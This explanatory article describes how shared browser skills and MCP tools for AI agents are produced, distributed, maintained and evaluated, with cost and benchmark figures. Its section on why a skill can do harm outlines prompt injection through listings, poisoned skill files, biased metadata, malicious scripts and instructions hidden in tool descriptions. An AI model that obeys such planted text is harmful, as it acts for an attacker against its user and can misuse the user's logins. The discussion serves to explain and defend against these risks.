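# Shared MCP browser skills for AI agents and their supply-chain risks

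## What browser skills are and how they reach an agent

A browser skill is a stored set of instructions that an AI agent can follow to do a task on a particular website. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a page, clicking a button or running a command, and other software carries them out. Companies and volunteers began to share browser skills publicly in the first half of 2026, so an agent can now use a skill that a stranger's agent wrote. The agent then doesn't have to figure out the site again, but it takes a stranger's text, and sometimes code, into a program that may hold its user's logins.

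Suppose a user asks an agent to find guitars on sale in New York on Craigslist, the classified-advertising site. An agent with no skill opens the search page and asks the browser for an outline of its elements. According to Browse.sh's *Craigslist Search Listings*, the outline has more than ten thousand fragments, none of them a recognisable link to a listing. Clicking through takes about three turns per listing. The agent might notice that the page fetches its data from an address on Craigslist's own servers, which returns up to 360 listings at once. But the first number in each listing looks like the listing's ID and is only an offset from a base number elsewhere in the response, so a link that uses the offset alone leads to a missing page. The server also picks the city from the requester's network address, so an agent on a machine near San Francisco that asks for New York guitars gets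 San Francisco guitars, with no error message.

An agent with the skill has all this information from the start. It sends one request with a New York postcode and a search radius, adds the offsets to the base number and builds the links. In a test on 28 May 2026, such a request from a machine in the San Francisco area returned 928 results for "guitar" in New York. The company behind the skill reports that it cuts the cost of a run from about $0.22 to about $0.12.

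### The agent, its browser and its tools

A browser agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and the results of earlier steps, then produces an action. The surrounding program performs the action in a browser and adds the outcome to the model's input. This continues until the model produces an answer. When the session closes, whatever the model worked out about the site is lost unless some program has saved it. Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026), in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, use the term "discovery tax" for the effort repeated when different agents work out the same steps on the same sites.

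What an agent can do on a site depends on the browser session. For example, it can search Craigslist without a login, but needs one to read someone's mail. Websites recognise a logged-in user by cookies, small pieces of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request. A site therefore treats an agent acting in a browser with those cookies as the user. The Hermes agent from Nous Research starts a clean local browser by default, but its user can attach it to a browser that is already running or opt in to a copy of their everyday browser profile, including its logins.

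Besides clicking and typing, an agent can call tools, which are functions that other software runs on request. A common way to supply them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic launched in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The AI application gets a list of tools from the server and passes it to the model. When the model picks one, the application sends the server the tool's name and inputs. The announcement of the protocol's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a sample call to a tool named "search" with the input "otters". According to the same announcement, the protocol's main software libraries are downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

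Each tool comes with a tool description, the text the model uses to determine what the tool does. Cloudflare's *WebMCP* describes a demonstration hotel site with a tool named `search_location`, whose description is "Find me a hotel in a specific location". After the agent calls it with "Paris", the page offers another tool for filtering the results. The model relies only on a tool's name, input format and description, so whoever writes the description influences when the model uses the tool.

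The hotel site relies on WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. The page registers some of its functions, the agent finds them and calls one, and the browser runs it inside the user's session. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* contrasts this with "actuation", in which the agent imitates a person's clicks and typing. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* explains that WebMCP tools belong to the current tab, whereas an MCP server, despite the similar name, can work with no page open. The draft comes from a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium and is not on the consortium's standards track.

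### SKILL.md and what a browser skill contains

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Its main file is usually SKILL.md. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how the loading happens in stages, to keep the model's input short:

1. At start-up the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's standing instructions.
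2. If a task seems to match, the agent reads the whole of that skill's SKILL.md.
3. SKILL.md may point to further documents in the folder, which the agent opens only when it needs them.
4. The folder may also hold scripts, and the agent can run a script without the model ever reading it.

Other companies have built the same scheme with different defaults. In Cloudflare's *Agent Skills*, scripts run only if the developer has switched that on.

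A browser skill may be an agent skill of this kind, devoted to one website, or it may be a ready-made tool that does the same job. (Google's "Skills in Chrome" are a different thing. Ismail (2026), in *Turn your best AI prompts into one-click tools in Chrome*, describes them as saved prompts, which a user can run on whatever page is open.)

The Craigslist skill runs to 217 lines and shows most of what such a file can hold. It gives URL patterns with slots for the city, category and search terms. One pattern narrows a search to part of a region, which cut the results for San Francisco rentals from 9,798 to 253. The file also describes an undocumented endpoint, the address from which Craigslist's own page gets its data, and explains codes whose meanings were not public, including 20 for bicycles and 96 for musical instruments. It sets a limit of one request per second.

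If the data address is unreachable, the agent instead loads the ordinary search page and picks out titles, prices and dates with page selectors, which are patterns that match particular pieces of a page's code. On the test page, these found 200 listings and 184 prices; the other 16 items were free or had no stated price. According to the skill, this route uses roughly a hundred times the resources of the direct one.

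Some skills include code as well as instructions. Browserbase, which runs the Browse.sh catalogue, keeps helper scripts for sites such as Amazon and OpenTable next to the instructions. Each skill in Unbrowse, a system built by Tham and colleagues, contains a SKILL.md file, a generated program for calling the site, and a file of login credentials. They say the credentials stay encrypted on the user's machine and only the rest goes to the shared index.

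### Four ways a browser skill arrives

The most familiar way to give an agent a browser skill is to install a file from a registry, which is a catalogue of skills or MCP servers. A registry open to outside publishers is a marketplace. Browserbase's *Browse.sh, a catalog of browser skills for the agentic future* introduced Browse.sh, a registry of browser skills that started with about a hundred entries. The user types one command to copy a skill into a folder on their machine, and the agent loads it from there. A visitor who finds nothing suitable can name a website and a task, and Browserbase's software then works out a new skill on the live site and publishes it in the catalogue for everyone.

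A hosted server supplies recipes on request, so there is no file to install. The agent connects to the MCP server of Browserless, another company that rents out browsers, and checks whether it has recipes for the site before starting work. If it does, the agent requests the one it wants and receives the instructions. Browserless' *Skillful Thinking* explains that the company merges new findings into existing recipes and withdraws those that stop working, so the same request may return different text a week later. Browserless also used to run a public catalogue website but has retired it.

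At least one recipe, the Craigslist one, also appears to have moved between these services. Browserless' *Craigslist Search Listings* (2026), updated on 13 July, matches the Browse.sh text almost word for word, including the test date and the count of 184 prices, but replaces the Browse.sh commands with Browserless ones. Browserless describes it as the record of a live agent session and does not mention Browse.sh, so someone who gets the recipe from Browserless could not tell from it where the text originated.

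A proxy or a browser extension can add tools while the agent is browsing. A proxy sits between the agent and its tools or model, and can read, add to or change what passes between them. In February 2026, Joakim Sælemyr announced WebMCP Hub, where people and agents upload tool definitions for sites that have none of their own. *A hub for webMCP configurations* (Sælemyr, 2026) offers a Chrome extension that fetches these definitions. The proxy *MoltBrowser-MCP* also draws on the idea of a shared pool of site-specific tools. The extension from WebMCP-org's *MCP-B* passes along the tools a page already offers, rather than tools from outsiders, so that desktop applications such as Claude can call them.

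The last possibility is that the website publishes the tools. Shopify, which hosts online shops, provides ten WebMCP tools on every storefront that uses its Liquid template system. Since 25 August 2026, the browser in OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app has been able to use them, for some accounts, to search a shop and fill a basket. One tool takes the shopper to the checkout but does not complete the purchase. Third parties can still be involved, although this looks like the safest arrangement because the agent is already dealing with the site. Shopify wrote its storefront tools, rather than the shopkeepers. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, has a preview service that adds WebMCP tools to a customer's pages on their way to the browser. As Search Engine Journal concludes, the site owner may not be the only party shaping what the agent sees.

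### How quickly the format spread

Anthropic introduced skills for its Claude models in October 2025 and made the format an open standard on 18 December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes agent Skills an open standard* (2025). OpenAI had already adopted skills by then, as The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms* noted. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, found the specification short enough to read in a few minutes and thought it heavily under-specified. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that marketplaces held tens of thousands of third-party skills by March 2026, and by August researchers had access to a collection of 138,000. A general registry such as skills.sh's *The Agent Skills Directory* now installs the same package for Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, GitHub Copilot and many other agents.

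Catalogues of browser skills came later and are far smaller. WebMCP Hub dates from 17 February 2026 and the Unbrowse paper from April. skills.sh's *AutoBrowse* (2026) shows that the registry first recorded Autobrowse, the software that writes Browserbase's skills, on 22 April, and counts 2,800 installations. The first full Craigslist skill followed on 30 April. Browserless claims hundreds of recipes. Attackers have far fewer browser skills to target, and researchers far fewer to sample, than the 138,000 general skills, which is probably why most of the measured attacks concern agent skills in general.

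### Why a skill can do harm

A language model receives its user's request, the tool descriptions, the skill and the web page's text as one stream of input, with no reliable marker of which parts it should treat as instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the input that makes the agent follow instructions from someone other than its user. For example, a Craigslist seller could try it by including a sentence addressed to AI agents in a listing.

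A skill is more useful to an attacker than a listing, because the agent loads a skill in order to follow it. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) calls the file "operational text" for this reason, and *SkillsMetric* (2026) treats injection through skill packages as separate from injection through user input. Tools that a website publishes carry the same danger. According to Search Engine Journal, Chrome's security guidance warns of instructions hidden in a tool's name, inputs or description.

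A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component they chose to install or use. In ordinary software, that might be a code library that thousands of programs depend on. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes the same risk in skills, which an attacker can poison before publication or alter later through an update. A supply-chain attack on a skill can also be a prompt injection, since the poisoned skill may contain nothing but an injected instruction.

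A skill may also contain a harmful program. Anthropic built the format to hold both instructions and code because each is poorly suited to some tasks. A model can sort a list by writing it out again in order, but a sorting program uses far less computation and gets the same result every time. The model is still needed to decide which list the user meant. An attacker can therefore target several parts of a skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026) separates the metadata, which can bias the agent towards picking the skill, from the instructions, which can hijack the agent, and from the scripts.

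A skill without scripts can still be harmful, because an agent with access to a command line will often run commands it finds in the instructions. The Craigslist skill, which is harmless, is itself a list of requests and commands for the agent to issue. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from sources they trust and otherwise to read every file first. Users can read a file from Browse.sh first, but this is much harder with a recipe that the agent fetches from a server in the middle of a task.

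## How one agent's browsing becomes a skill for others

Software writes most of the browser skills in these catalogues. An agent does a task on a website, and other software turns the record into instructions. Four companies run such systems: Browserbase, Browserless, Unbrowse and Browser Use, which offers browser agents as a cloud service. Browserbase sends an agent to a site specifically to produce a skill. The other three draw skills from tasks their users' agents are already doing, so a user may supply a skill to strangers without intending to. Nearly everything public about how these systems work comes from the companies themselves.

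### The Duo login skill

Many universities that use Canvas for coursework protect it with Duo, which requires a second proof of identity after the password. During login, Duo shows a prompt about whether to trust the device. The first Browser Use agent to encounter this prompt needed eight extra calls to get past it, according to the company's co-founder Zunic in *Web Agents That Actually Learn*. In doing so, it found that the button it needed has a fixed identifier in the page's code, `dont-trust-browser-button`.

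When a task ends, a second agent reads the full record of the run and works out what the first agent would have needed to know to finish in one to three calls. For Duo, it wrote a three-step recipe: detect the prompt, click the button with that identifier, and keep checking until the browser moves to the next page. A Browser Use skill also holds a URL pattern and the number of steps a later agent can skip. Another 254 agents have since encountered the Duo prompt, and Zunic reports that none had to work out the steps again.

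Before Browser Use saves a skill, a separate language model reads it and rejects it if it contains email addresses, login tokens or other data about a particular user. A skill that passes becomes available to every user of the platform, which handles hundreds of thousands of tasks a day. Zunic doesn't name the models that write and filter the skills. The company does not retrain any model on the results, so everything the agents have learned about Duo is in the text of the skill.

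### Repeating a task until it settles

Browserbase's Autobrowse starts with a task that someone types in, such as booking a table on OpenTable. An inner agent attempts the task in a live browser. An outer agent then reads the record of the attempt and notes in a file, strategy.md, where the inner agent stalled, guessed or did unnecessary work. The next attempt starts from those notes. Once further attempts are no longer getting noticeably cheaper or shorter, Autobrowse writes a SKILL.md file and any helper scripts. Browserbase usually allows only three to five attempts because it wants a reliable path rather than the best possible one. A copy of Autobrowse's instructions on SkillsMP, another skill registry, lists an Anthropic API key as a requirement, so Autobrowse presumably uses a Claude model.

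The Craigslist skill shows why the repetition is useful. Craigslist's server sends each listing's location as a number, along with a table for looking it up. The number 1 stood for San Francisco in the third attempt but for the East Bay in the fourth, although the search was the same. An agent that had done the task only once could easily have recorded the number's meaning as permanent, and later users would have received listings with the wrong locations. The skill instead instructs agents to look up the number in the table sent with each response.

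Repeated attempts also give the agent more chances to find a shortcut. On a federal grants portal, Autobrowse found an address that returned every current grant at once, so it no longer had to crawl through 28 pages. Browserbase attributes discoveries like this partly to luck, since the agent varies its approach between attempts.

According to the history included in the version of the Craigslist skill in Browserbase's post, the agent settled on its method on 30 April 2026, after four attempts. The skill was tested further the next day on car and apartment listings in New York, San Francisco and Boston, and that day's work also showed that adding a postcode gets results for the right city. So the four attempts had missed a fault that would have affected anyone searching a distant city. Browserbase doesn't say how many of its other skills had a second round of testing.

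Autobrowse can also fail to produce anything. Browserbase tried it on a state catalogue that required no login and had all 167 rows in the page's code. After four attempts costing about $24, the agent still hadn't returned all the rows at once because its answers kept exceeding the model's output length limit. An ordinary Python script of about 200 lines then extracted them all in under a second.

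The finished file contains no transcript or screenshots. Neither of Browserbase's posts about Autobrowse mentions a filter for personal data. Autobrowse needs one less than Browser Use does, because its runs start from a typed task rather than a customer's session, but a task that requires a login could still leave private details in the agent's notes. Skills requested on the Browse.sh website go into the public catalogue but, according to an audit on skills.sh, an installed copy of Autobrowse saves new skills in the user's own agent skill folder.

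### Recipes from customers' sessions

Browserless records the task, commands, addresses visited and time taken for every agent session that goes through its MCP server. Its software then checks whether the session produced any lasting knowledge about the site. Browserless doesn't say whether this check uses a model or fixed rules, or which model writes the recipe.

The company says that visiting time.is to read the time produces no skill, because any agent could do it unaided. Searching for one book on Goodreads may produce a skill for finding any book there by title, ISBN or Amazon product number. Later sessions can broaden a skill. For example, a skill for listing all sales can gain a country filter after an agent has used that filter.

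Before a candidate becomes a skill, Browserless removes credentials and one-off parameters, presumably including the name of the book. It doesn't separately mention removing names, addresses or other personal details that a user might have put in the task. Anyone who signs in to the MCP server or has a token for the company's service can then use the finished skill.

### Routes from network traffic

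Unbrowse relies less on what the agent does on the page than on the requests the page sends in the background, such as those that load Craigslist's search results. While the agent browses, Unbrowse records these requests and discards those for advertising, analytics and static files. Tham and colleagues describe the filter as a set of rules based on the response's format (structured data suggests a useful request) and layout, the pattern of the address and the type of request.

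The software extracts what the paper calls a route from the remaining requests. A route consists of the address, the inputs it accepts, the layout of the response and the kind of login it requires. To find the number of stars on a GitHub project, for example, an agent would get the address and the expected fields from the route, then fetch the current number itself. The paper doesn't name a model that writes the accompanying instructions. The developers tried Unbrowse on 20 websites that were new to it. It published skills for 18 and found no address to record on the other two. The shared index held about 10,000 addresses from more than 500 websites when the developers wrote the paper.

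The published skill leaves out login credentials, but the paper doesn't explain how the software would recognise something like an account number inside an address. It is also unclear when sharing happens. Tham and colleagues describe a system that captures and publishes a new skill in the same process. According to the Unbrowse README, cleaned-up route information is shared only "when you explicitly publish". The two may describe different versions of the program, so a user who cares about the difference would need to check the version they have.

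Other agents find a published skill by searching the index and pay a small fee to install it. Under the initial design, about 70% of that fee goes to the people whose agents discovered or improved the route. Unbrowse merges skills for the same website when their addresses overlap, and records who contributed each one. It splits the money according to the size of each person's changes, which it estimates from the lines altered and how much the description differs from the previous version. Tham and colleagues admit that someone could inflate their share with many small edits. For now, the only safeguard is that Unbrowse ignores edits below a minimum size.

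### Maintenance

A recipe stops working when its website changes, so each provider needs a way to detect broken recipes. Browser Use asks agents to vote on the skills they use and to give a written reason for each vote. The agent that writes the skills uses the reasons for negative votes to edit the recipe. The Duo skill went through three versions this way as agents ran into unusual cases. Browser Use also merges nearly identical skills and retires any skill whose score falls below −3.

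That threshold probably works better for new skills than for popular ones. Zunic doesn't give the formula, but suppose the score is votes in favour minus votes against. If all 254 agents had voted for the Duo skill and Duo then redesigned its prompt, retiring the skill would take 258 votes against. Editing matters more in that case, because one well-reasoned complaint could lead to a repair.

Browserless counts the successes and failures that agents report when they use a recipe, and automatically removes a recipe that drops below a threshold it hasn't published. Its skill pages warn that a recipe is a snapshot of what worked when the system captured it.

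Unbrowse checks for outdated recipes without waiting for a complaint. Every six hours, the copy of the program on each user's machine repeats some of the recorded requests and compares the responses with the layouts on file. If a field has disappeared or now holds a different type of data, the program marks the address for another check. It repeats only requests that are supposed to fetch data without changing anything, because repeating an order would place a second one. The check therefore leaves out the recipes whose mistakes would do the most harm. It also compares only layouts, not values, so it would miss a price field that used to include tax and no longer does.

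Reliability and age also affect which route an agent gets. Unbrowse ranks search results by a weighted score:

score = 0.40 × similarity to the request + 0.30 × reliability + 0.15 × freshness + 0.15 × verification

Freshness is 1/(1 + d/30), where d is the number of days since the last update. A route updated today scores 1, and one not updated for 30 days scores 0.5. Freshness has a weight of only 0.15, so those 30 days lower the route's total score by 0.075 out of a possible 1, assuming every part of the score runs from 0 to 1. An old route that closely matches the request will therefore often rank above a fresh one that matches less well. The developers chose the weights by judgement and plan to adjust them with data from real use.

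Automatic retirement is unfinished in the version the paper describes. The program has a place to count consecutive failures, but no rule yet uses the count, so someone has to retire a failing skill manually. Browserbase's posts about Autobrowse describe in detail how it creates a skill but mention no votes, failure counts or scheduled checks afterwards.

### What the providers check before sharing

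Browser Use's filter checks only for private data, so a skill can pass it and still be wrong or harmful. Zunic asks whether one bad skill could affect everyone, and offers the voting system as the answer. But votes arrive only after agents have used the skill, so the first users are in effect the testers. He gives no figure for how often the filter misses private data.

Browserless runs a broader check. It examines each candidate recipe for malicious code in its extractors (the scripts that pull data out of a page), attempts to send data elsewhere, leftover credentials and relevance to the site. It also analyses the success reports for attempts to rig them. The company hasn't said how it does this or how often a bad recipe gets through, and it doesn't claim to rerun the recipe before saving it.

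Browserless also records who ran the session behind each skill. This would help the company trace a bad recipe to an account and find other recipes from the same source. It's less clear that the record helps the people who use the recipe. Browserless' *Scout Platform Documentation Lookup* (2026), a recipe for searching a software company's manuals, gives a version number and a date and states that it comes from a live agent session, but it doesn't name the contributor.

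Browse.sh's *lookup-scout-docs* has almost the same text. The Browse.sh copy credits Browserbase's network for reaching the site, while the Browserless copy credits an unnamed network. Both include a sample result with a page size of 234,432 bytes, although each attributes the download to its own company's tool. A second Scout recipe seems to be duplicated too, since Browserless' *Look Up Scout Product, Pricing, Integration, and Use-Case Info* (2026) and Browse.sh's *lookup-scout-product-info* share a title and a summary. With the Craigslist recipe, that makes three. Browserless may have rerun each recipe with its own tools before publishing it, but a reader can't tell that from the label.

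Browserbase gives "verified" badges to skills from partners, including the expense-management company Ramp and the app builder Lovable. It doesn't say in its announcement how a skill qualifies. Ramp's and Lovable's skills operate the companies' own products, so the badge seems to indicate where a skill comes from. That is useful because Ramp is less likely than a stranger to publish a skill that misuses Ramp. But the badge isn't evidence that anyone has tested the skill or examined its code.

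Unbrowse checks that a skill has the required fields, valid data layouts and a description that isn't blank. It rejects a skill with serious faults and publishes one with minor faults but adds a warning. The design calls for at least half of a skill's addresses to work and at least one to be verified. But the software in the paper doesn't try any of the addresses at this stage, so a skill could pass with none that work.

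### What "tested" means

When these companies describe a skill as tested or reliable, they mean at most that an agent completed the task with it. Under the Autobrowse instructions on skills.sh, the outer agent continues until the task "passes consistently", which means a handful of runs with Browserbase's usual limit. Checking for completion catches broken links and missing buttons, but it can't show that the agent completed the task the way the user would have wanted.

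The Duo skill is a good illustration. Judging by the button's name, the recipe tells Duo not to trust the browser. A recipe that clicked the opposite button would presumably reach Canvas just as well, and would leave behind a browser that Duo might not challenge next time. The runs would look equally successful, and agents would have no obvious reason to vote against either recipe. (Someone could exploit the same blind spot on purpose, which is a matter for later sections.)

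Other entries in the public catalogue also show that completion guarantees little. In Browse.sh's *A browser CLI for your AI Agents*, the entry for the Indonesian perfume site Ruwangi has "laki-laki" (men) in its name, but its description is of a list of women's perfumes. Another entry is named `create-a-skill-for-finding-verifiying-li`, which looks like somebody's misspelled request cut off at a maximum length. A third is a leftover software test that checks the heading of example.com. According to the entry for aircraft seat maps on SeatGuru, the site closed in November 2025. The entry suggests alternatives, which will help an agent, but it can't provide a SeatGuru seat map. Browserbase calls the catalogue curated, yet these entries suggest that a skill can appear there without anyone reading it first.

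Most entries in the catalogue only look things up, so mistakes of this kind do their users little harm. A few also take actions, including one that reserves a 7 a.m. fitness studio class for a signed-in member the second booking opens. Its description recommends leaving it to run unattended overnight, so if it picks the wrong class, the member won't find out until morning.

### Checks by outsiders

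The available independent checks cover the programs that make skills more than the skills themselves. Gen Agent Trust Hub rated Autobrowse medium risk in an audit dated 23 April 2026 and published on skills.sh. One of its concerns was that Autobrowse writes new skills straight into the folder the user's agent loads them from, so the program can extend what the agent does.

ClawHub's *Unbrowse Openclaw* is harsher about an Unbrowse package. It accepts that the package works as described, but objects that the package reads the browser's login cookies, reuses traffic from logged-in sessions and keeps sensitive data, with too few limits to be installed automatically. This is consistent with the developers' statement that credentials stay on the user's machine, because ClawHub objects to how much the package collects there. ClawHub recommends a separate browser profile and test accounts, which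 would rule out much of the ordinary use Unbrowse is supposed to learn from.

Both reviews assess security and don't measure whether a recipe returns the right answer. The Tessl registry has a place for such results. It lists some of Browserbase's general skills, but not the recipes for particular websites, and rates their security risk as low. The section on how they affect an agent's work reads "No eval scenarios have been run".

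## What reusing a skill saves, and when it fails

An agent doing a task on an unfamiliar website has to find out how the site works before it can do the task. With a skill, the agent can skip most of that first step, but it still has to read the skill, send the requests and interpret the results.

Browserbase reports that a Craigslist search cost $0.22 without the skill and $0.12 with it, which suggests that exploration made up roughly $0.10, or a little under half, of the cost without the skill. Browserbase doesn't say how many runs it averaged, how often the agent found the right listings with and without the skill, or how much the four attempts that produced the skill cost.

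### When a skill pays for itself

Without knowing what the attempts cost, we can only estimate the break-even point. A skill that costs S to make and saves e per run pays for itself once the number of runs exceeds S/e. If each of the four attempts cost $0.22, the same as an ordinary run, then S is $0.88. With a saving of $0.10 per run, S/e is 8.8, so the skill pays for itself on the ninth run.

The true figure could be higher, because Autobrowse's outer agent costs money too. At $0.44 per attempt, the skill would break even on the eighteenth run. Some attempts also produce nothing. The failed experiment on the state catalogue cost about $24, as much as the Craigslist skill saves in 240 searches.

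Someone who downloads the finished skill from Browse.sh saves money from the first run, since Browserbase has already paid for the attempts. Sharing makes economic sense because nine people who each search Craigslist once together save enough to justify a skill that none of them had reason to make alone. But if the site changes and someone has to redo the skill, the savings from later runs have to cover that new cost.

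The saving also depends on how often the skill works compared with exploration. Measured by cost per successful search, the Craigslist skill would stop saving money if its success rate fell below about 55% of the unaided agent's ($0.12/$0.22).

### Unbrowse's adoption condition

Unbrowse charges for its routes, so its developers had to ask when an agent should pay. Tham and colleagues answer that it should do so only if

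f_route < c_rediscovery

where f_route is the total of the fees for using a shared route, and c_rediscovery is the expected cost of working the route out again:

c_rediscovery = c_latency + c_compute + c_tokens + p_fail × c_retry

- c_latency is the value of the time lost while pages load and the agent takes one step after another.
- c_compute is the cost of running the browser, which needs about 500 MB of memory.
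- c_tokens is the model provider's charge for the text the model reads and writes while it works out the page.
- p_fail is the probability that the attempt in the browser fails, and c_retry is the cost of trying again.

Searching the index costs $0.001 to $0.005, and installing a skill costs a one-time fee of $0.005 to $0.02. Website owners who sign up can add a charge of $0.001 to $0.01 per use. Tham and colleagues estimate that rediscovery costs $0.10 to $0.53, with the model's tokens as the largest expense at the upper end. The fees for a first use total at most $0.035, about a third of the lowest estimate for rediscovery.

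The margin is probably smaller in practice. The estimate uses the prices of Claude Opus 4, an expensive model, and rediscovery would cost less with a cheaper one. Tham and colleagues also put the cost of repeating a task at zero on sites that charge nothing. This leaves out the cost of the model that chooses the route and reads the result, which probably isn't free, given Browserbase's figure of $0.12.

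The condition also allows for failure in the browser but not for failure of the shared route. Suppose the route fails with probability q, and the agent then has to explore anyway. Paying for the route is worthwhile only if f_route + q × c_rediscovery < c_rediscovery, or

f_route < (1 − q) × c_rediscovery

With fees of $0.035 and a rediscovery cost of $0.10, the condition holds when q is below 0.65. An unreliable route can therefore still be worth trying if the agent notices when it fails. If the agent accepts a wrong answer, the loss depends on what the user does with it and could be far more than $0.10. The condition also omits the risk that a route compromises the agent, which the next section covers.

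### How much faster a known route is

Tham and colleagues compared the speed of Unbrowse with that of Playwright, a library for controlling a browser from a script, on 94 websites. The tasks were all lookups, such as checking the weather in a city. Unbrowse took 950 milliseconds on average and Playwright took 3,404. Unbrowse was faster on every site and finished in under 100 milliseconds on 18 of them.

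These are close to the best conditions for Unbrowse. The developers chose sites already in its index and timed the third run, after two runs to fill the cache. They used one laptop on a home connection in Singapore. They also left out any task where the Playwright script couldn't produce the same output. On the nine sites behind a firewall such as Cloudflare's, the speedup was smaller, and the test included no sites that block all traffic from outside a browser. One of the three authors works for Unbrowse and the other two are at the National University of Singapore.

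The choice of comparison matters most, because the Playwright script already contained the selectors for the right parts of the page. Neither side had to explore, so the test measures only the time saved by not loading a page in a browser. A skill probably saves more time for an agent that would otherwise have to explore the page, but the test didn't measure that.

Tham and colleagues also timed the first run on each of the 20 new websites from the last section. Unbrowse took a median of 8.2 seconds and a mean of 12.4 seconds to learn the site and return a result. One site in ten took 22 seconds or longer. Later requests took a median of 0.64 seconds.

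The developers say that a popular route typically makes up for this slow start within three to five uses. On average, the first run takes about 9.0 seconds longer than Playwright and each later run saves about 2.5 seconds, so Unbrowse is faster in total by the fourth later use, which fits that estimate. A route that took 22 seconds to discover would need eight later uses. This comparison again leaves out the work of writing the Playwright script.

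### Whether agents succeed more often

The better evidence on success rates comes from research groups outside the catalogue companies. Reusable browser skills are older than the catalogues. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) stored routines from past tasks as plain-language instructions for the agent. SkillWeaver (2025) had an agent explore a website and turn what it learned into Python functions.

In *WEBXSKILL*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches. Each skill has a program that carries out the actions and a plain-language explanation of every step. They extracted 591 skills from recordings of agents doing made-up tasks and tested them on 154 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that runs its own copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab. GPT-5 completed 59.7% of the tasks without skills and 69.5% with them. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, skills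 raised its success rate from 71.9% to 86.1%.

*Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Jiang, Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains for BrowserBC, a system that turns recordings of people browsing into written skills with no program attached. With these skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 60.5% to 81.4% on 258 harder WebArena tasks and from 32.9% to 68.4% on 152 tasks on live websites.

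BrowserBC was tested under easier conditions, however. Its skills came from demonstrations of the same family of tasks as the test, and on the live websites each task came with the one skill that matched it. The software that wrote those skills could also use the benchmark's grading rubric, although the researchers removed answers before testing. The results are therefore a fair guide to how an agent performs when it repeats a known task with the right skill, but a poor guide to how it performs when it has to find a skill for something new. A company, Einsia.AI, backs the work.

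*Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillMigrator, a system meant to reduce the number of decisions the model has to make. It stores a sketch of the page with each skill, so that a skill learned on a forum's posting form can fill in a shop's review form. On the full set of 812 WebArena tasks, GPT-4.1 needed an average of 5.4 decisions per successful task with SkillMigrator, against 5.9 with PolySkill, the best of the earlier skill systems tested. The paper describes this 8.5% reduction as a saving at a matched success rate, but SkillMigrator completed 45.7% of the WebArena tasks, 3.6 percentage points below PolySkill's 49.3%.

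| Study | WebArena tasks | Model | Success without and with skills | Actions per task without and with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 154 | GPT-5 | 59.7%, 69.5% | 10.4, 9.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 258 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.5%, 81.4% | 31.2, 22.7 |
| He and colleagues | 812 | GPT-4.1 | 38.5%, 45.7% | 6.5, 5.4 (successful tasks only) |

The rows aren't comparable because the studies used different tasks and counted actions differently. Within each row, skills raised the success rate by 7 to 21 points and cut the number of actions by 11% to 27%. The reduction in cost could be smaller because the agent also has to read the skills, with up to 20 candidates shown on each page in Wang and colleagues' study. They also found that letting GPT-5 choose up to three actions at a time, without skills, lowered the average from 10.4 steps to 9.8, about half the reduction achieved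 with skills.

Some skills do more harm than good. Before adding a skill to the library, Wang and colleagues run it in a test environment and discard it if it fails. When they skipped this check, the success rate fell to 55.2%, lower than with no skills. This matters for the catalogues because Unbrowse publishes skills without trying their addresses, and Browserless doesn't claim to rerun its recipes.

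### Skills written by people and by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests general agent skills rather than browser skills, but it has the best comparison of skills from different authors. Agents attempted 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. People had prepared and reviewed skills for each task, and these curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent program. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

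For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before starting the task. This lowered the success rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skills. In some cases the agent never opened the skills it had written. In others it used up effort writing them, or wrote something false and then followed it.

This result shouldn't count heavily against Autobrowse, which writes a skill only after several attempts on the live site. *SkillGenBench* (2026) notes that the agents in SkillsBench wrote each skill for a single task and used it immediately. An agent that hasn't yet tried the task can record little beyond what it already believes.

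Other evidence suggests that software writes better skills when it can make repeated attempts. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves its skills round by round. On SkillsBench tasks, the system scored 60.7%, against 56.4% with human-curated skills, 45.5% with none and 42.9% with skills the agent simply wrote for itself. So software can write skills as good as those of human experts, at least when it can test them against a reliable measure of success. A browser agent on a live site can usually rely only on its own judgment of whether it finished the task.

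### Whether a weaker model can do the work

A common argument for skills is that an expensive model can work out a task once and a cheap model can then repeat it. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 30 WebArena tasks that only required looking things up. With skills written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger agent completed 80% of the tasks and the cheaper one 77%, a difference of one task. The skills raised the stronger agent's score by 20 points and the cheaper one's by 24, so the cheaper agent with skills did better than the stronger one without them. Skills written by a weaker model, Qwen-3.7-plus, helped neither agent much.

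Thirty tasks is a small sample, with a margin of error of about 15 points on each score. The larger studies give a less consistent picture:

- In SkillsBench, with the same agent program, MiniMax M3 completed 53.0% of tasks with curated skills, slightly more than GPT-5.5 without them (51.5%). GPT-5.4 Mini reached only 41.4% with skills. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model in the test, went from 16.0% to 20.1%.
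- In Wang and colleagues' browser tests, the open model Qwen-3.5-122B rose from 45.5% to 53.9%, still short of the 59.7% that GPT-5 managed unaided.

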